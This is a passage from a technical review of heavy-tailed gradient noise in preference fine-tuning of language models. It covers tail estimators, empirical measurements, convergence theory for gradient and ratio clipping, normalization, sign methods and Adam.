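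The Hill estimator, from 1975, uses only the k largest values in a sample. It divides each of them by the (k+1)th largest value and averages the logarithms of these ratios. The estimated tail index is 1 divided by that average. This works well if the k values lie in a power-law tail, but the formula returns a number even if they don't. For the absolute values of a large Gaussian sample, the largest 10% give an index of about 4.7 and the largest 1% give about 9. The estimate keeps rising as the cutoff moves outward because a Gaussian has no power-law tail. A Hill estimate at a single cutoff is therefore weak evidence of a power-law tail.

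Kurtosis is the average fourth power of the deviations from the mean, divided by the squared variance. It is 3 for a Gaussian. Garg and colleagues use its fourth root, which is about 1.3 for a Gaussian, and they rely on it in their main results because it requires neither symmetry nor a stable distribution. It has its own limits:

- True kurtosis is infinite for any tail index of 4 or less, so it can't separate an index of 3, where the variance is finite, from an index of 1.5, where it is not.
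- In a sample of n numbers, kurtosis can't exceed roughly n − 2. With 64 gradients the limit is 62, or 2.8 after taking the fourth root. For power-law data the measured value grows with the sample, so comparisons need samples of equal size.
- A value above the Gaussian one doesn't require a power law. The exponential distribution, whose tail falls off faster than any power, has a kurtosis of 9, or 1.7 on the fourth-root scale.

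### PPO on simulated robots

The fullest study of heavy tails in a method used for preference fine-tuning is still the 2021 paper by Garg and colleagues. They trained PPO agents to move jointed bodies in eight tasks in the MuJoCo physics simulator, using 30 random seeds per experiment. For each measurement, they froze the networks and computed the kurtosis of gradient lengths over a batch of 64 samples. They mostly used PPO without its three clipping rules.

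The researchers began with the first gradient step on each new batch of data, when every probability ratio is still 1 and the policy gradient for one sample is the gradient of the action's log-probability times the advantage. At this step, the gradients of both the policy network and the critic became heavier-tailed as training went on, slightly more so for the policy. When the researchers divided out the advantage, the rest of the gradient stayed light-tailed throughout training for both networks. The advantages showed the same rise in kurtosis as the full gradients.

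Nearly all of that rise came from negative advantages. Positive advantages and the critic's value estimates stayed light-tailed, and the agents' returns grew only slightly heavier-tailed before leveling off. The researchers suggest that the critic overestimates the value of situations in which the agent then acts badly, which would turn some ordinary mistakes into very large negative advantages.

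PPO then takes many more steps on the same data. The researchers followed 320 of these steps at three points in training: at the start, when an agent had reached half of its best reward, and at its best reward. The tails of both the policy gradient and the probability ratios grew heavier with each reuse of the data. When the researchers divided the gradient by the ratio, the gradient's tails no longer grew heavier. This is expected because PPO fixes the advantages before the first step, and a Gaussian policy over continuous movements can produce power-law ratios. The effect was strongest early in training and weakened as agents approached their best performance.

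Three experiments tested whether the heavy tails harm training. In the first, the researchers capped negative advantages at a threshold they tuned separately for each task. PPO improved on five of the eight tasks, though some of the improvement may be due to the extra tuning. In the second, they raised the number of passes over each batch from 10 to 20 and 30 in the version without clipping. The ratios became heavier-tailed, training became unstable and rewards fell. The extra passes also meant more optimization on stale data, which could have caused these problems by itself, although the researchers checked that the average divergence between successive policies stayed limited.

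The third experiment replaced PPO's clipping rules with the median-of-means estimator, which splits a batch into blocks, averages the gradients within each block, and takes the geometric median of those averages, the point with the smallest total distance to all of them. An extreme sample can distort its own block's average but hardly moves the median. On seven tasks, PPO with this estimator and no clipping came close to the performance of standard PPO with all its clipping rules, but did not beat it. Garg and colleagues conclude that the main benefit of PPO's clipping rules is to offset heavy tails.

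The evidence is consistent with that conclusion but doesn't establish it, because a geometric median also dampens disagreement between blocks when the noise is mild. The theorem behind the estimator assumes a finite covariance, so it covers noise that is occasionally large but not noise with a tail index below 2. For a failure probability of 1%, and ignoring constants, the estimator reduces the error bound from 10 times the typical error to about 2 times. Because the study mainly measured kurtosis, it shows that the tails became heavier during training but not that the variance was infinite.

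There is good reason to doubt that these findings carry over to language models, where the two factors that caused the tails are much more limited. Group normalization in GRPO caps the advantage, and a finite vocabulary keeps the ratios from having a power-law tail. DPO uses neither advantages nor ratios, so its gradients can be heavy-tailed only if the gradients of the log-probabilities are, and those stayed light-tailed in the robot experiments. But the robot policies chose a handful of continuous movements at each step, while a language model's response is a long string of discrete tokens, some of them very rare. The robot results therefore don't show that DPO's gradients are light-tailed in language models.

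PPO with a critic and a learned reward model is the closest match to the setting Garg and colleagues studied. If the critic badly overestimates some prompts, the same kind of negative outlier could appear. Researchers could apply Garg and colleagues' method almost unchanged, dividing out one factor at a time and measuring what is left.

### Pretraining and supervised fine-tuning

Three papers from 2026 measured gradient noise in language models, but none measured it during preference fine-tuning. *Tight Complexity of Muon under Heavy-Tailed Noise* (Zhang and Lin, 2026) reports the clearest numbers. Zhang and Lin pretrained a 287-million-parameter version of nanochat, Andrej Karpathy's small open-source language model, on 882 million tokens. At each of eight checkpoints, they split 8,192 text sequences into 32 batches of 256, subtracted the average gradient from each batch gradient, and applied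 the stable-law estimator to the differences for each weight matrix.

The index differed sharply between parts of the network. It was close to 2 for the attention matrices, which control how tokens draw on one another. In the feed-forward part of each block, the matrix that expands the signal (MLP-up) had slightly heavier tails than attention, and the matrix that compresses it again (MLP-down) had an index between about 1.18 and 1.27. An image classifier with 2 million parameters, measured in the same way, had an index between 1.12 and 1.25.

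An index of 1.2 does not necessarily mean here that averaging barely reduces the noise, because Zhang and Lin pooled all the coordinates of a matrix with all 32 batches. They call the result a descriptive estimate for the pooled coordinates. Under their rule for choosing the block size, the MLP-down blocks hold 8,192 numbers, as in the two-scale example above, where purely Gaussian noise gave an index of 1.20.

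The scale of the noise plausibly varies across the coordinates of this matrix. The gradient of an MLP-down weight is proportional to the activity of the neuron that feeds it, and nanochat sets negative activity to zero and squares the rest. Weights fed by rarely active neurons would therefore have much less noise than weights fed by the most active ones. The attention matrices mostly receive inputs that the network has just rescaled to a common size, so their noise should be more even. These differences in scale would produce the observed pattern without any heavy tail across batches. A simple check would be to divide each coordinate's noise by its standard deviation over the batches and run the estimator again, though nobody seems to have done this. The check would need many more than 32 batches to reveal a tail.

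An index near 2 makes infinite variance unlikely in the attention matrices, but it doesn't prove that their noise is Gaussian. Sums of m draws from a power law with index 3 also grow like √m when m is large, so the estimator gives about 2 for them too.

Yu, Tao and colleagues (2026), in *Sign-Based Optimizers Are Effective Under Heavy-Tailed Noise*, sampled individual gradient coordinates and looked at how their noise varied between batches, which avoids the pooling problem here. They pretrained nanoGPT, a small GPT-2-style model, on web text. Before training began, the histograms of the sampled coordinates had more extreme values than a Gaussian would. Such plots show that the noise isn't Gaussian, but they don't show that its tail follows a power law or that its variance is infinite.

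Yu and colleagues attribute heavy tails in language modeling to Zipf's law, the steep drop in frequency from common words to rare ones. A parameter tied to a rare word receives a substantial gradient only in the few batches where the word matters. Preference data contain rare words too. But an untrained model gives nearly every token about the same probability, so it is a poor proxy for a model that already writes fluently. Many fine-tuning runs also freeze the word-embedding parameters, which are the most directly tied to single words.

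Of the three, Sahin, Kaya and colleagues (2026) used the setup closest to preference fine-tuning, in *Robust Langevin Sampling under State-Dependent Heavy-Tailed Noise*. They fine-tuned Qwen3-4B, a pretrained model with 4 billion parameters, on multiple-choice science questions from the OpenBookQA dataset. They used LoRA, which freezes the original weights and trains small matrices added to them. At five checkpoints, they computed the gradient over the full training set and measured how far the gradients of 1,239 batches of four questions were from it. They did the same with 420 batches for a version of the model that also reads images, using yes/no questions about medical scans from the SLAKE dataset.

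This is the right quantity to measure, since it compares whole batches at a fixed checkpoint. The analysis is much weaker. The researchers fitted the squared distances with a shifted and scaled stable distribution on the positive numbers, whose parameter b lies between 0 and 1, and compared histograms of the real and simulated distances. Every member of this family has an infinite mean, so every fit implies infinite variance for the gradient noise. A good match therefore can't count in favor of infinite variance over finite variance. If the squared distance has a tail index of b, the distance itself has an index of 2b, which makes the fits easier to compare with other results:

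| Training step | OpenBookQA: fitted b | Implied tail index | SLAKE: fitted b | Implied tail index |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.200 | 0.40 | 0.287 | 0.57 |
| 1,250 | 0.200 | 0.40 | 0.200 | 0.40 |
| 2,500 | 0.200 | 0.40 | 0.578 | 1.16 |
| 3,750 | 0.607 | 1.21 | 0.730 | 1.46 |
| 5,000 | 0.837 | 1.67 | 0.972 | 1.94 |

At three of the five OpenBookQA checkpoints, the fitted index was 0.2, the lowest value the search allowed. An index of 0.4 would also mean that the average distance is infinite, which contradicts the theory in the same paper, since that theory requires a finite moment of some order above 1. The fitting procedure gave extra weight to the peak of the histogram and discarded simulated values outside the plotted range, so it mainly matched the bulk of the distribution, and the tail had little influence on the result.

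The histograms show that a minority of batches had much larger errors than the rest. A model that answers most questions confidently and gets a few wrong would be expected to produce this pattern even without a power law. Sahin and colleagues present firmer evidence that the average size of the error grew with distance from the final parameters in both datasets. Yu and colleagues likewise found that noise grew roughly in proportion to the gradient. Both findings are reasons not to pool measurements from different stages of a run.

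### Where DPO concentrates its weight

The nearest evidence for DPO itself comes from *On the Sparsity of Direct Preference Optimization* (Sasaki and Sato, 2026), which approximates each preference pair's margin m as a linear function of the parameters. This is reasonable if training changes the parameters only a little. The total change in the parameters is then a weighted sum of the pairs' gradient directions at the start of training. Each pair's weight is the logistic factor σ(−β × m) summed over the whole run.

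If the model can satisfy all the pairs at once, easy pairs soon reach large margins and their weights shrink, while hard pairs continue to affect the update for longer. Sasaki and Sato prove that, under these assumptions, the direction of the update in the long run depends only on a subset they call support pairs, by analogy with the support vectors in support vector machines.

The experiments used two GPT-2 models, with 124 million and 355 million parameters, and 1,000 preference pairs. After one epoch (one pass over the data), the 10% of pairs with the most cumulative weight accounted for about 11% of the total, close to the 10% expected from an even split. After 1,000 epochs, they accounted for 40–44%. Normal DPO runs are far shorter, so the results for larger models are more relevant. In full fine-tuning of models with 7 to 8 billion parameters, weight concentrated on a small subset of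 pairs within three epochs.

This result shows that a minority of pairs can dominate a DPO run, but not that the noise at any one step is heavy-tailed. Suppose 100 of the 1,000 pairs keep a logistic factor of 0.5 for all 1,000 epochs, while the other 900 keep it for 153 epochs before it drops to zero. The first group accumulates 42% of the total weight, about the share found in the experiment, yet no pair's weight rises above its starting value. The hard pairs dominate because they keep their weight for longer, whereas a heavy tail requires rare gradients that are far larger than the others at the same step.

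Concentration makes late training noisier relative to its signal. In the example, a batch of 64 pairs contains about six active ones after epoch 153, but sometimes two or eleven, so the average gradient varies more from batch to batch. The kurtosis of the weights is then about 8, well above the Gaussian value of 3, so a researcher who measured only kurtosis might well report heavy tails, even though no weight exceeds 0.5.

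Cumulative weight also doesn't account for the size of each pair's gradient. If hard pairs tend to have long responses or many rare tokens, their gradients could be both persistent and large, and the tails could grow heavier late in training. Sasaki and Sato's other main finding was that, in models from 124 million to 9 billion parameters, more than 90% of the entries in a pair's gradient were close to zero at the start of training. They attribute this to tokens that the two responses share, whose contributions cancel. With so many tiny entries and a few large ones, the stable-law estimator would probably give a low index, the sign of heavy tails, for pooled DPO gradients whether or not the noise across pairs is heavy-tailed.

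### A measurement that would settle it

A direct test would freeze a model partway through a DPO run and compute the gradient of each preference pair separately. It would record the length of each pair's noise vector, both for the whole model and for each weight matrix. Tracking a few thousand individual parameters across pairs would show whether single coordinates behave differently from the whole vector.

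This would take little compute, about as much as two epochs of training on the same pairs. One pass over the data computes the average gradient, and a second computes each pair's distance from that average, then discards the pair's gradient. This avoids storing thousands of gradients, which would be impractical because each one takes up 28 gigabytes at standard precision for a model with 7 billion parameters.

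The sample has to be large because only the most extreme gradients provide information about the tail. The standard error of a Hill estimate is roughly the tail index divided by √k, where k is the number of largest values used. If the true index is 1.5 and k is 100, the error is about 0.15, small enough to distinguish 1.5 from 2. If the tail begins at the largest 1% of gradients, getting 100 of them takes 10,000 preference pairs. The analysis should report Hill estimates over a range of cutoffs, and kurtosis at a fixed sample size. Applying both estimators to simulated Gaussian noise with the same scales and correlations as the real gradients would show how far each one errs when the tail isn't heavy.

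Measuring how gradient noise shrinks as batch size grows can test for heavy tails without a tail estimator. Averaging B pairs should shrink the typical noise by a factor of √B if the variance is finite, and by less if the tail index is below 2. Measuring the noise with batches of 1, 4, 16, 64 and 256 pairs would also show whether a tail visible in single pairs still matters at the batch sizes developers use.

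Measuring gradients at different checkpoints can help locate the cause of a heavy tail. At the first step, every DPO pair has a margin of 0 and the same weight, so any heavy tail must come from the log-probability gradients. Later checkpoints would show what the changing weights add. Dividing each gradient by its weight, or by the length of the response, would separate the effects of these factors, much as Garg and colleagues did. For online training, the equivalent is to sample many outputs from a frozen model, record their gradients with the advantages the training code would use, and measure the same outputs again after several updates, once the ratios have moved away from 1.

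Infinite-variance theories describe these runs well if the Hill estimates level off below 2 as the cutoff moves outward and the noise falls more slowly than 1/√B as the batch size B grows. If the estimates keep rising and the noise falls as 1/√B, the large gradients come from a skewed distribution with finite variance. The tails may also differ between layers, in which case a few weight matrices could determine when norm clipping shrinks the whole model's gradient.

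## How do clipping and normalization change convergence?

Because nobody has measured the tail index of gradient noise in preference fine-tuning, convergence theory gives only conditional answers: if the tails are this heavy, clipping saves this many steps. Most of the theory rests on one assumption. For some power p above 1 and no higher than 2, the noise satisfies

E‖g − ∇F‖^p ≤ σ^p

at every setting of the parameters. Here g is the batch gradient, ∇F is the gradient over all the data, E is the average over batches, and σ is a constant. With p = 2 this is the classical assumption of finite variance. A smaller p admits heavier tails. Noise with a tail index of 1.5 meets the assumption for any p below 1.5, although its variance is infinite.

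The theorems bound the number of steps before the length of ∇F falls below a target. Because a neural network's loss is non-convex, with many separate valleys, a small gradient guarantees only that the loss is nearly flat at that point, and the model there may still be poor.

### How much slower is training without clipping?

Stochastic gradient descent (SGD) subtracts the learning rate η times each batch gradient from the parameters. Zhang and colleagues show how it can fail when the gradient noise has infinite variance, using a model with a single parameter x and the loss x²/2, whose gradient is x. If training starts at the minimum, x = 0, the first step moves x to −η times the noise. The average of x² is then η² times the variance of the noise, so it is infinite however small η is, and it remains infinite at every later step.

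This failure depends on averaging the square of x. In the same example, the average of |x|^p after one step is at most η^p × σ^p, which is finite. Fatkhullin, Hübler and Lan (2025) measure progress this way in *Can SGD Handle Heavy-Tailed Noise?* and prove that plain SGD converges on bowl-shaped losses like this one about as fast as any method can, with learning rates that do not depend on p. Yu and colleagues still describe SGD as divergent under heavy-tailed noise, arguing that Fatkhullin and colleagues assume a bound on the whole gradient and not just the noise. The September 2026 version of *Can SGD Handle Heavy-Tailed Noise?* resolves this objection for smooth non-convex losses, where its proof assumes a bound only on the noise.

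On non-convex losses, though, clipping is faster. Zhang and colleagues prove that after K steps of clipped SGD, the gradient length is at most a constant times

K^(−(p − 1)/(3p − 2)).

The denominator in their theorem is printed as 3p − 1, evidently a misprint, because the paper's summary table and lower bound both have 3p − 2. For plain SGD, Fatkhullin and colleagues get an exponent of −(p − 1)/(2p). To halve the gradient length, the number of steps must be multiplied by the following factors.

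| p | Clipped SGD | Plain SGD |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 16 | 16 |
| 1.5 | 32 | 64 |
| 1.2 | 256 | 4,096 |

No learning-rate schedule that is fixed in advance and never increases can close the gap between plain and clipped SGD. Heavy tails still slow convergence with clipping, and Zhang and colleagues prove that in the worst case no method relying on noisy gradients can beat the clipped rate by more than a constant factor. At p = 2, clipping does not change the exponent in the convergence rate.

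Clipping and normalization have a larger advantage over plain SGD when only one run is possible. Fatkhullin and colleagues show that on non-convex losses, the number of steps plain SGD needs contains a factor of δ^(−1/(p − 1)), where δ is the probability that a run misses its target. Reducing δ from 10% to 1% multiplies the steps by 100 when p is 1.5, and by 100,000 when p is 1.2. For clipped and normalized methods, the number of steps grows only with a power of log(1/δ), and the same reduction in δ doubles log(1/δ).

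Suvorikova, Gladin and colleagues (2026), in *Clipped or Unclipped?*, study the milder case in which the variance is finite and p can exceed 2. For convex losses (those with a single valley), their error bound for unclipped SGD after N samples has a Gaussian part proportional to √(log(4/δ)/N) and an outlier part proportional to δ^(−1/p) × N^(−(1 − 1/p)). The outlier part shrinks faster as N grows. With p = 3, and ignoring constants, it falls below the Gaussian part after about 50 samples if δ is 1%, but only after about 84,000 if δ is 0.01%. Beyond that point, clipping does not necessarily reduce the larger part of the error. If preference gradients have a tail index above 2, which nobody has ruled out, clipping may mainly protect against very unlucky runs.

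### The threshold

Lowering the clipping threshold reduces noise but biases the average gradient more. If a gradient has length ℓ and the threshold is c, then for any p between 1 and 2, clipping shortens it by at most ℓ^p / c^(p − 1), and its squared length afterward is at most ℓ^p × c^(2 − p). Averaged over batches, the first expression bounds the bias and the second bounds the noise.

When p is 1.5, raising the clipping threshold tenfold divides the upper bound on the bias by 3.2 and multiplies the upper bound on the squared noise by 3.2. When p is 1.2, the same change divides the bias bound by only 1.6 and multiplies the noise bound by 6.3, so heavier tails make the trade-off much worse.

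The rate of Zhang and colleagues comes from balancing the two. Leaving out constants, and with the best learning rate, noise contributes about √(c^(2 − p)/K) to the squared gradient length after K steps, while bias contributes about c^(−2(p − 1)). The two are equal when

c = K^(1/(3p − 2)),

and the squared gradient length is then K^(−2(p − 1)/(3p − 2)), the square of their rate. With p = 1.5, a run of 10,000 steps should have a threshold about 2.5 times as high as a run of 1,000 steps.

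Developers mostly choose a small fixed clipping threshold, such as the 0.25 that Hübler and colleagues cite from language modelling, and keep it whatever the length of the run. The usual convergence proofs for infinite variance do not cover a fixed threshold, because it leaves a bias that never shrinks.

### Where clipped training settles

Suvorikova and colleagues give a formula for this bias in a simple case. Take the loss x²/2 again, with noise of +9 with probability 0.1 and −1 otherwise. The noise averages zero, so unclipped training settles at x = 0. Now clip at 3. At x = 0, a gradient of 9 becomes 3, while a gradient of −1 stays as it is. The average is 0.3 − 0.9 = −0.6, so the updates push x upward. They balance where

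0.1 × 3 + 0.9 × (x − 1) = 0,

which gives x = 0.67. Suvorikova and colleagues prove that if the learning rate shrinks at a suitable speed, training converges to this point with certainty. A longer run only gets closer to the wrong answer.

The same numbers can also represent a disagreement between examples. Training on 10% of the examples alone would put x at −9, and training on the other 90% would put it at 1. The mean is 0 and the median is 1. For any clipping threshold c below 9, training converges to x = 1 − c/9, so lowering the threshold moves the result from the mean toward the median, which does not depend on how far the minority's position is from the majority's.

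This noise takes only two values, with a standard deviation of 3, so it has no heavy tail. Koloskova, Hendrikx and Stich (2023), in *Revisiting Gradient Clipping*, prove that finite variance does not rule out the bias at any clipping threshold c. For any c up to twice the standard deviation σ, there is a loss on which clipped SGD can settle only where the norm of the full gradient is at least σ/12. For larger c, the lower bound is σ²/(6c). They also prove that on any loss that meets their smoothness condition, the bias is at most a constant times the smaller of σ and σ²/c, so the lower bounds match this upper bound up to a constant factor. In the example, σ/12 is 0.25, and the full gradient where training settles is 0.67.

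Symmetric noise removes the bias, because clipping then cuts equally from both sides. It can still cost accuracy. Suvorikova and colleagues consider the average of x over a long run, again with curvature 1 and a fixed threshold. For noise ξ, its variance is proportional to

E[min(ξ², c²)] / P(|ξ| < c)².

Clipping lowers the numerator by trimming the noise. It also lowers the denominator, because a clipped gradient no longer responds to small changes in x. With Gaussian noise, the change in the denominator always has the larger effect, so clipping raises the variance, by 11% at a threshold of one standard deviation and by 57% at a threshold near zero. But clipping can lower the variance for other noise distributions, even ones with finite variance. With Student's t noise with 3 degrees of freedom (tail index 3), a threshold near zero cuts the variance from 3 to 1.85.

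Larger batches reduce the bias if averaging comes before clipping. For batches of 64 in the example, the average noise has a standard deviation of 0.375 and practically never reaches the threshold of 3, so ordinary norm clipping leaves x at 0. Per-example clipping comes before averaging and leaves x at 0.67 whatever the batch size. Heavier tails weaken the benefit of averaging first. Near a flat point, the upper bound on the bias of norm clipping falls by a factor of roughly B^(p − 1) for a batch of B examples. For B = 64, that factor is 64 at p = 2, 8 at p = 1.5 and 2.3 at p = 1.2.

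Whether a fixed threshold helps also depends on how long training lasts. Suvorikova and colleagues trained a click predictor on 12.4 million logged recommendations, weighting each record to correct for how the logging system had picked the item. The largest weight was 12,500, so a few records produced very large gradients. They chose a threshold of 5 in separate validation runs, then compared the error at the 95th percentile of runs. At the run length used to choose the threshold, the error with clipping was 0.63 times that of unclipped SGD. The ratio rose to 0.79 after 4.2 million samples and to 1.89 after 33.6 million.

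### Gradient normalization, signs and Muon

Normalization removes the clipping threshold. Hübler and colleagues prove that normalized SGD, with the right learning rate and batch size, reaches the same exponent as clipped SGD. It also matches the lower bound in how the number of steps depends on σ, the curvature and the starting loss, which earlier results for clipping had not done. The right settings depend on those quantities and on p, which developers do not know. Without that knowledge, the guarantee weakens to the exponent in the plain SGD column above.

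In the proof, outliers do little harm because every step has the same length, so progress depends only on the angle between the batch gradient and the full gradient. The cosine of that angle lies between −1 and 1 however long the batch gradient is, so one extreme batch can waste at most one step.

However, normalized steps must point in the right direction on average, which requires averaging gradients before normalizing them. With one example per batch, the theorem guarantees only that the full gradient falls to about the size of the noise. In the two-valued example, normalized SGD settles at the median, x = 1, with one example per batch, and at about 0.06 with batches of 64. To reach the optimal rate, the batch size must grow with the length of the run. At p = 1.5 it must grow like the number of steps to the power 1.5, which is impractical. Momentum, a running average of recent gradients,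 can provide the needed averaging with small batches.

Hübler and colleagues compared tuned versions of clipped SGD and normalized SGD on small recurrent language models trained from scratch on Penn Treebank and WikiText-2. Training losses were similar over 300 epochs and five random seeds, which is unsurprising because clipping was active at every step in these runs. Normalized SGD had one fewer setting to tune.

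Sign methods normalize each parameter separately. SignSGD with momentum moves every parameter by the same amount, in the direction given by the sign of its averaged gradient. Lion adds a second averaging rate. Muon normalizes each weight matrix as a whole. It decomposes the averaged gradient matrix into perpendicular directions, each with a strength called a singular value, and sets every strength to 1, so a direction that one extreme batch inflated contributes no more to the update than the others.

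Yu and colleagues prove that under heavy-tailed noise, all three methods converge with the same rate exponent as clipped SGD, without needing a clipping threshold. Their noise assumption is looser than the standard one because it lets the noise grow in proportion to the gradient. Averaging gradients before taking signs is again essential. Ignoring constants, momentum in their theorem averages over about 100 steps of a 10,000-step run if p is 2, and about 250 if p is 1.5.

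When Yu and colleagues pretrained a small GPT-2-style model, Lion reached the same loss as AdamW (a common version of Adam) 1.07 times as fast, and Muon 1.32 times as fast. These results give little evidence about the cause of the speedup, because Muon differs from AdamW in more than its response to outliers, and Yu and colleagues did not test whether the advantage changed with the heaviness of the tails.

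### Clipping before Adam

Most developers clip the gradient and then pass it to Adam. What clipping adds depends on how often it is active.

If every batch gradient exceeds the clipping threshold c, clipping rescales them all to length c, so Adam receives normalized gradients multiplied by c. Adam divides the average gradient by the square root of the average squared gradient, so c cancels except for the effect of a tiny constant in the denominator, and halving the threshold has almost no effect. Adam alone evens out slow changes in gradient size because its averages adapt to them. Constant clipping also evens out differences from one batch to the next, so a batch of hard examples with a large gradient counts no more than a batch of easy ones.

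Rare clipping reduces gradient spikes and leaves ordinary gradients unchanged. An example with Adam shows the effect of an unclipped spike. One parameter's gradient is 1 at every step except for a single spike of 100. Adam keeps running averages of the gradient and its square, and by default the newest values have weights of 0.1 and 0.001. The spike raises these averages from 1 to 10.9 and 11, so the next step is 3.3 times its normal size. The average gradient recovers within a few dozen steps, but the average square takes a few thousand, which keeps later steps smaller than normal. A hundred steps after the spike, the parameter still moves at about a third of its normal speed.

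The spike moves the parameter about 30 normal steps too far, and the slowdown loses about 1,500 steps of progress. Clipping the spike to 5 would limit the first step to 1.4 times its normal size and nearly eliminate the slowdown. These numbers depend on the settings. If the newest squared gradient gets a weight of 0.05, as in many large training runs, the slowdown loses only about 100 steps.

Chezhegov and colleagues prove that clipping repairs Adam-type methods, but their proof covers a simplified Adam that keeps one scale for the whole gradient. Ordinary Adam keeps a separate scale for each parameter. When a batch produces an outlier in one layer, those scales slow only the parameters it reaches, whereas norm clipping shrinks the batch's contribution to every layer.

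Zhang and colleagues also argue for clipping each parameter's gradient separately. In their bounds for strongly convex losses, the error can grow with the number of parameters under norm clipping, but does not depend directly on that number under separate clipping. Their method, ACClip, sets each parameter's threshold from a running estimate of its gradient size. It outperformed Adam in pretraining and fine-tuning BERT, an early transformer language model. Norm clipping had sped up SGD there, but SGD still performed worse than Adam.

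### Does clipping work because of noise?

The case for heavy tails began with a correlation between gradient noise and which optimizer does better. Zhang and colleagues found heavy-tailed noise in BERT, where Adam beats SGD, and well-concentrated noise in an image classifier, where SGD beats Adam. Two other explanations that don't involve noise also fit these results.

The first concerns curvature, which measures how quickly the gradient changes as the parameters move. Where curvature is high, a long step overshoots. Koloskova and colleagues report that Zhang, He and colleagues found in 2019 that curvature during training was roughly proportional to gradient length. In a recurrent language model, it could be 1,000 times lower at the end of training than at the start. A learning rate that suits low-curvature regions is then far too high in high-curvature ones. Clipping helps because it shortens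 the step when the gradient is long, which is when curvature tends to be high.

Clipping can prevent divergence even when gradients are exact, as the loss x⁴ shows. Its gradient is 4x³, and a learning rate of 0.01 works well near x = 1. Starting from x = 10, however, the first step moves x by 40 to −30, the second moves it to 1,050, and training diverges. With the gradient clipped at 4, x moves by 0.04 per step and reaches 1 after 225 steps, where clipping stops. Without sampling noise, clipping never changes the direction of a step, so it introduces no bias. Koloskova and colleagues prove that in this setting clipping slows only the early phase, and that it allows higher learning rates when curvature varies as it does for x⁴.

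Kunstner, Chen and colleagues (2023) tested the noise explanation more directly by training with full batches, which have no sampling noise. *Linear attention is (maybe) all you need (to understand transformer optimization)* (2023) reports in its review of the dispute that Adam still beat SGD. If noise were the main reason for Adam's advantage, the gap should have closed.

In 2024 Kunstner, Milligan and colleagues proposed that class imbalance causes Adam's advantage over SGD on language models. Most words are rare, so each contributes little to the average gradient, and SGD learns them slowly. Adam divides by the size of the gradient, so the parameters tied to rare words get steps of ordinary size. Kunstner and colleagues use "heavy-tailed" to describe word frequencies, and the effect can occur without gradient noise.

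These results make Adam's success weak evidence for heavy-tailed noise. They are less relevant to whether to clip before Adam, because the full-batch experiment compared Adam with SGD, and a run without noise has no outlier batches to clip. Neither explanation necessarily applies to preference fine-tuning. The curvature measurements come from training from scratch, while fine-tuning starts from a trained model, usually with a low learning rate. That model has also already learned rare words, though it may not have learned rare kinds of preference.

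### Which assumptions does preference fine-tuning meet?

DPO meets the standard assumption at any fixed setting of the parameters, even with p = 2, because preference datasets are finite. Heavy tails can still slow training. *From Optimization to Generalization under Heavy-Tailed Data* (2026) proves that plain SGD can get worse as a heavy-tailed dataset grows, because a larger dataset is more likely to contain extreme examples that dominate training. Clipping prevents this.

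If gradient lengths have a tail index of 1.5, their variance over n examples typically grows like n^(1/3), so going from 10,000 pairs to a million multiplies it by about 4.6. When noise dominates, the number of steps in the classical bound for SGD grows by the same factor. Choosing p below 2 can give a better bound on the same data, since σ for p = 1.5 may be far smaller than the standard deviation.

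The other assumptions fit DPO better than online training.

| Assumption | DPO | PPO and GRPO |
|---|---|---|
| The loss has a lower limit | Yes, zero | Yes, if the reward has a maximum |
| Batch gradients are right on average | Yes, if batches are random draws | Generally no |
| The noise has a finite p-th moment | Yes at fixed parameters; σ unknown | Yes at fixed parameters for text of limited length, if rewards are finite; σ unknown |
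| Curvature has a fixed limit, or grows at most in proportion to the gradient | Not established | Not established |
| The optimizer is SGD, with a threshold suited to the run length | Rarely | Rarely |

In online training, ratio clipping, group normalization and the reuse of old outputs all shift the average gradient away from the gradient of the expected reward. One theorem of Hübler and colleagues for normalized SGD allows biased gradients. It requires a limit on the average distance between the gradient used and the true one, which includes any systematic error. The theorem then guarantees convergence only down to a gradient length of about the size of the error.

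Fine-tuning runs are also short, while the exponents describe convergence over very long runs. With 60,000 preference pairs and batches of 64, one epoch takes about 940 steps. Over so few steps, constants that the theorems bound only loosely may matter more than the exponents. The click-prediction experiment suggests that a fixed threshold helps most early in training, which would favor clipping in short runs, but its model had only 36 parameters and a convex loss.

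Even where the assumptions hold, a small gradient is a weak sign of success in DPO. The gradient can vanish because the margins have grown very large, even if the preferred responses have become less likely. Faster convergence to a flat point of the DPO loss may therefore produce a worse model earlier in training.

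## What does clipping the probability ratio do in online training?

Ratio clipping does not involve measuring a gradient, so the results on norm clipping do not apply to it. Researchers explain its benefit in two ways. It may remove extreme probability ratios, which would otherwise multiply some gradients and make their distribution heavy-tailed, or it may limit how much the model changes on one batch of outputs. Experiments on language models that distinguish these explanations mostly support the second when training makes only a few updates per batch, but extreme ratios seem to matter more when training reuses a batch many times.

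### When the gradient becomes zero

Zhang, Kim and colleagues (2026), in *Is the Importance Ratio Necessary for Stable Reinforcement Learning in LLMs?*, write the gradient from a single token as a product:

gradient = gate × ρ × A × ∇ log π(token).

Here ρ is the probability ratio and A is the advantage. Clipping sets the gate to 1 (open) or 0 (closed). The cases below use the usual range of 0.8 to 1.2.

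| Advantage | Ratio below 0.8 | Ratio from 0.8 to 1.2 | Ratio above 1.2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Positive | Gradient raises the probability, with a weight below 0.8 | Gradient raises the probability | Zero gradient |
| Negative | Zero gradient | Gradient lowers the probability | Gradient lowers the probability, with a weight that has no fixed limit |

If extreme ratios are the problem, clipping is only a partial solution, because it still lets gradients through at very high ratios when the advantage is negative.

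A token's probability ratio can still change after clipping sets its gradient to zero. Tokens share parameters, so other tokens' gradients can keep moving the ratio, and the clipped token has no gradient of its own to bring it back into the range. Training programs often split a batch of outputs into parts and make one update from each part. By the time a part is used, its tokens' ratios have changed only because of updates from earlier parts, and clipping removes a token's gradient if those updates have already moved its ratio far enough.

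Clipping mostly affects unlikely tokens. *What are Key Factors for Updates in RL for LLM Reasoning?* (2026) derives that the variance of the probability ratio is roughly proportional to (1 − π)², where π is the token's original probability. Measurements on about 54,000 tokens gave an exponent of 1.90 instead of 2. On the fitted curve, the ratio's standard deviation is about 0.07 for a very unlikely token and 0.008 for a token with probability 0.9. The edge of the clipping range is therefore about 3 standard deviations away for the first token and 25 for the second.

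With more updates per batch, rare tokens lose so much of their gradient that common tokens dominate. This reversal occurred in the same study when a 7-billion-parameter Qwen2.5 model was trained on mathematics with GRPO. It may help explain why researchers disagree about rare tokens. Yang and colleagues, who recommend reducing the influence of rare tokens, made 2 updates per batch, while another group, which reported gains from training only on tokens at positions where the model is uncertain, made 16.

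### Removing the ratio weight or the gate

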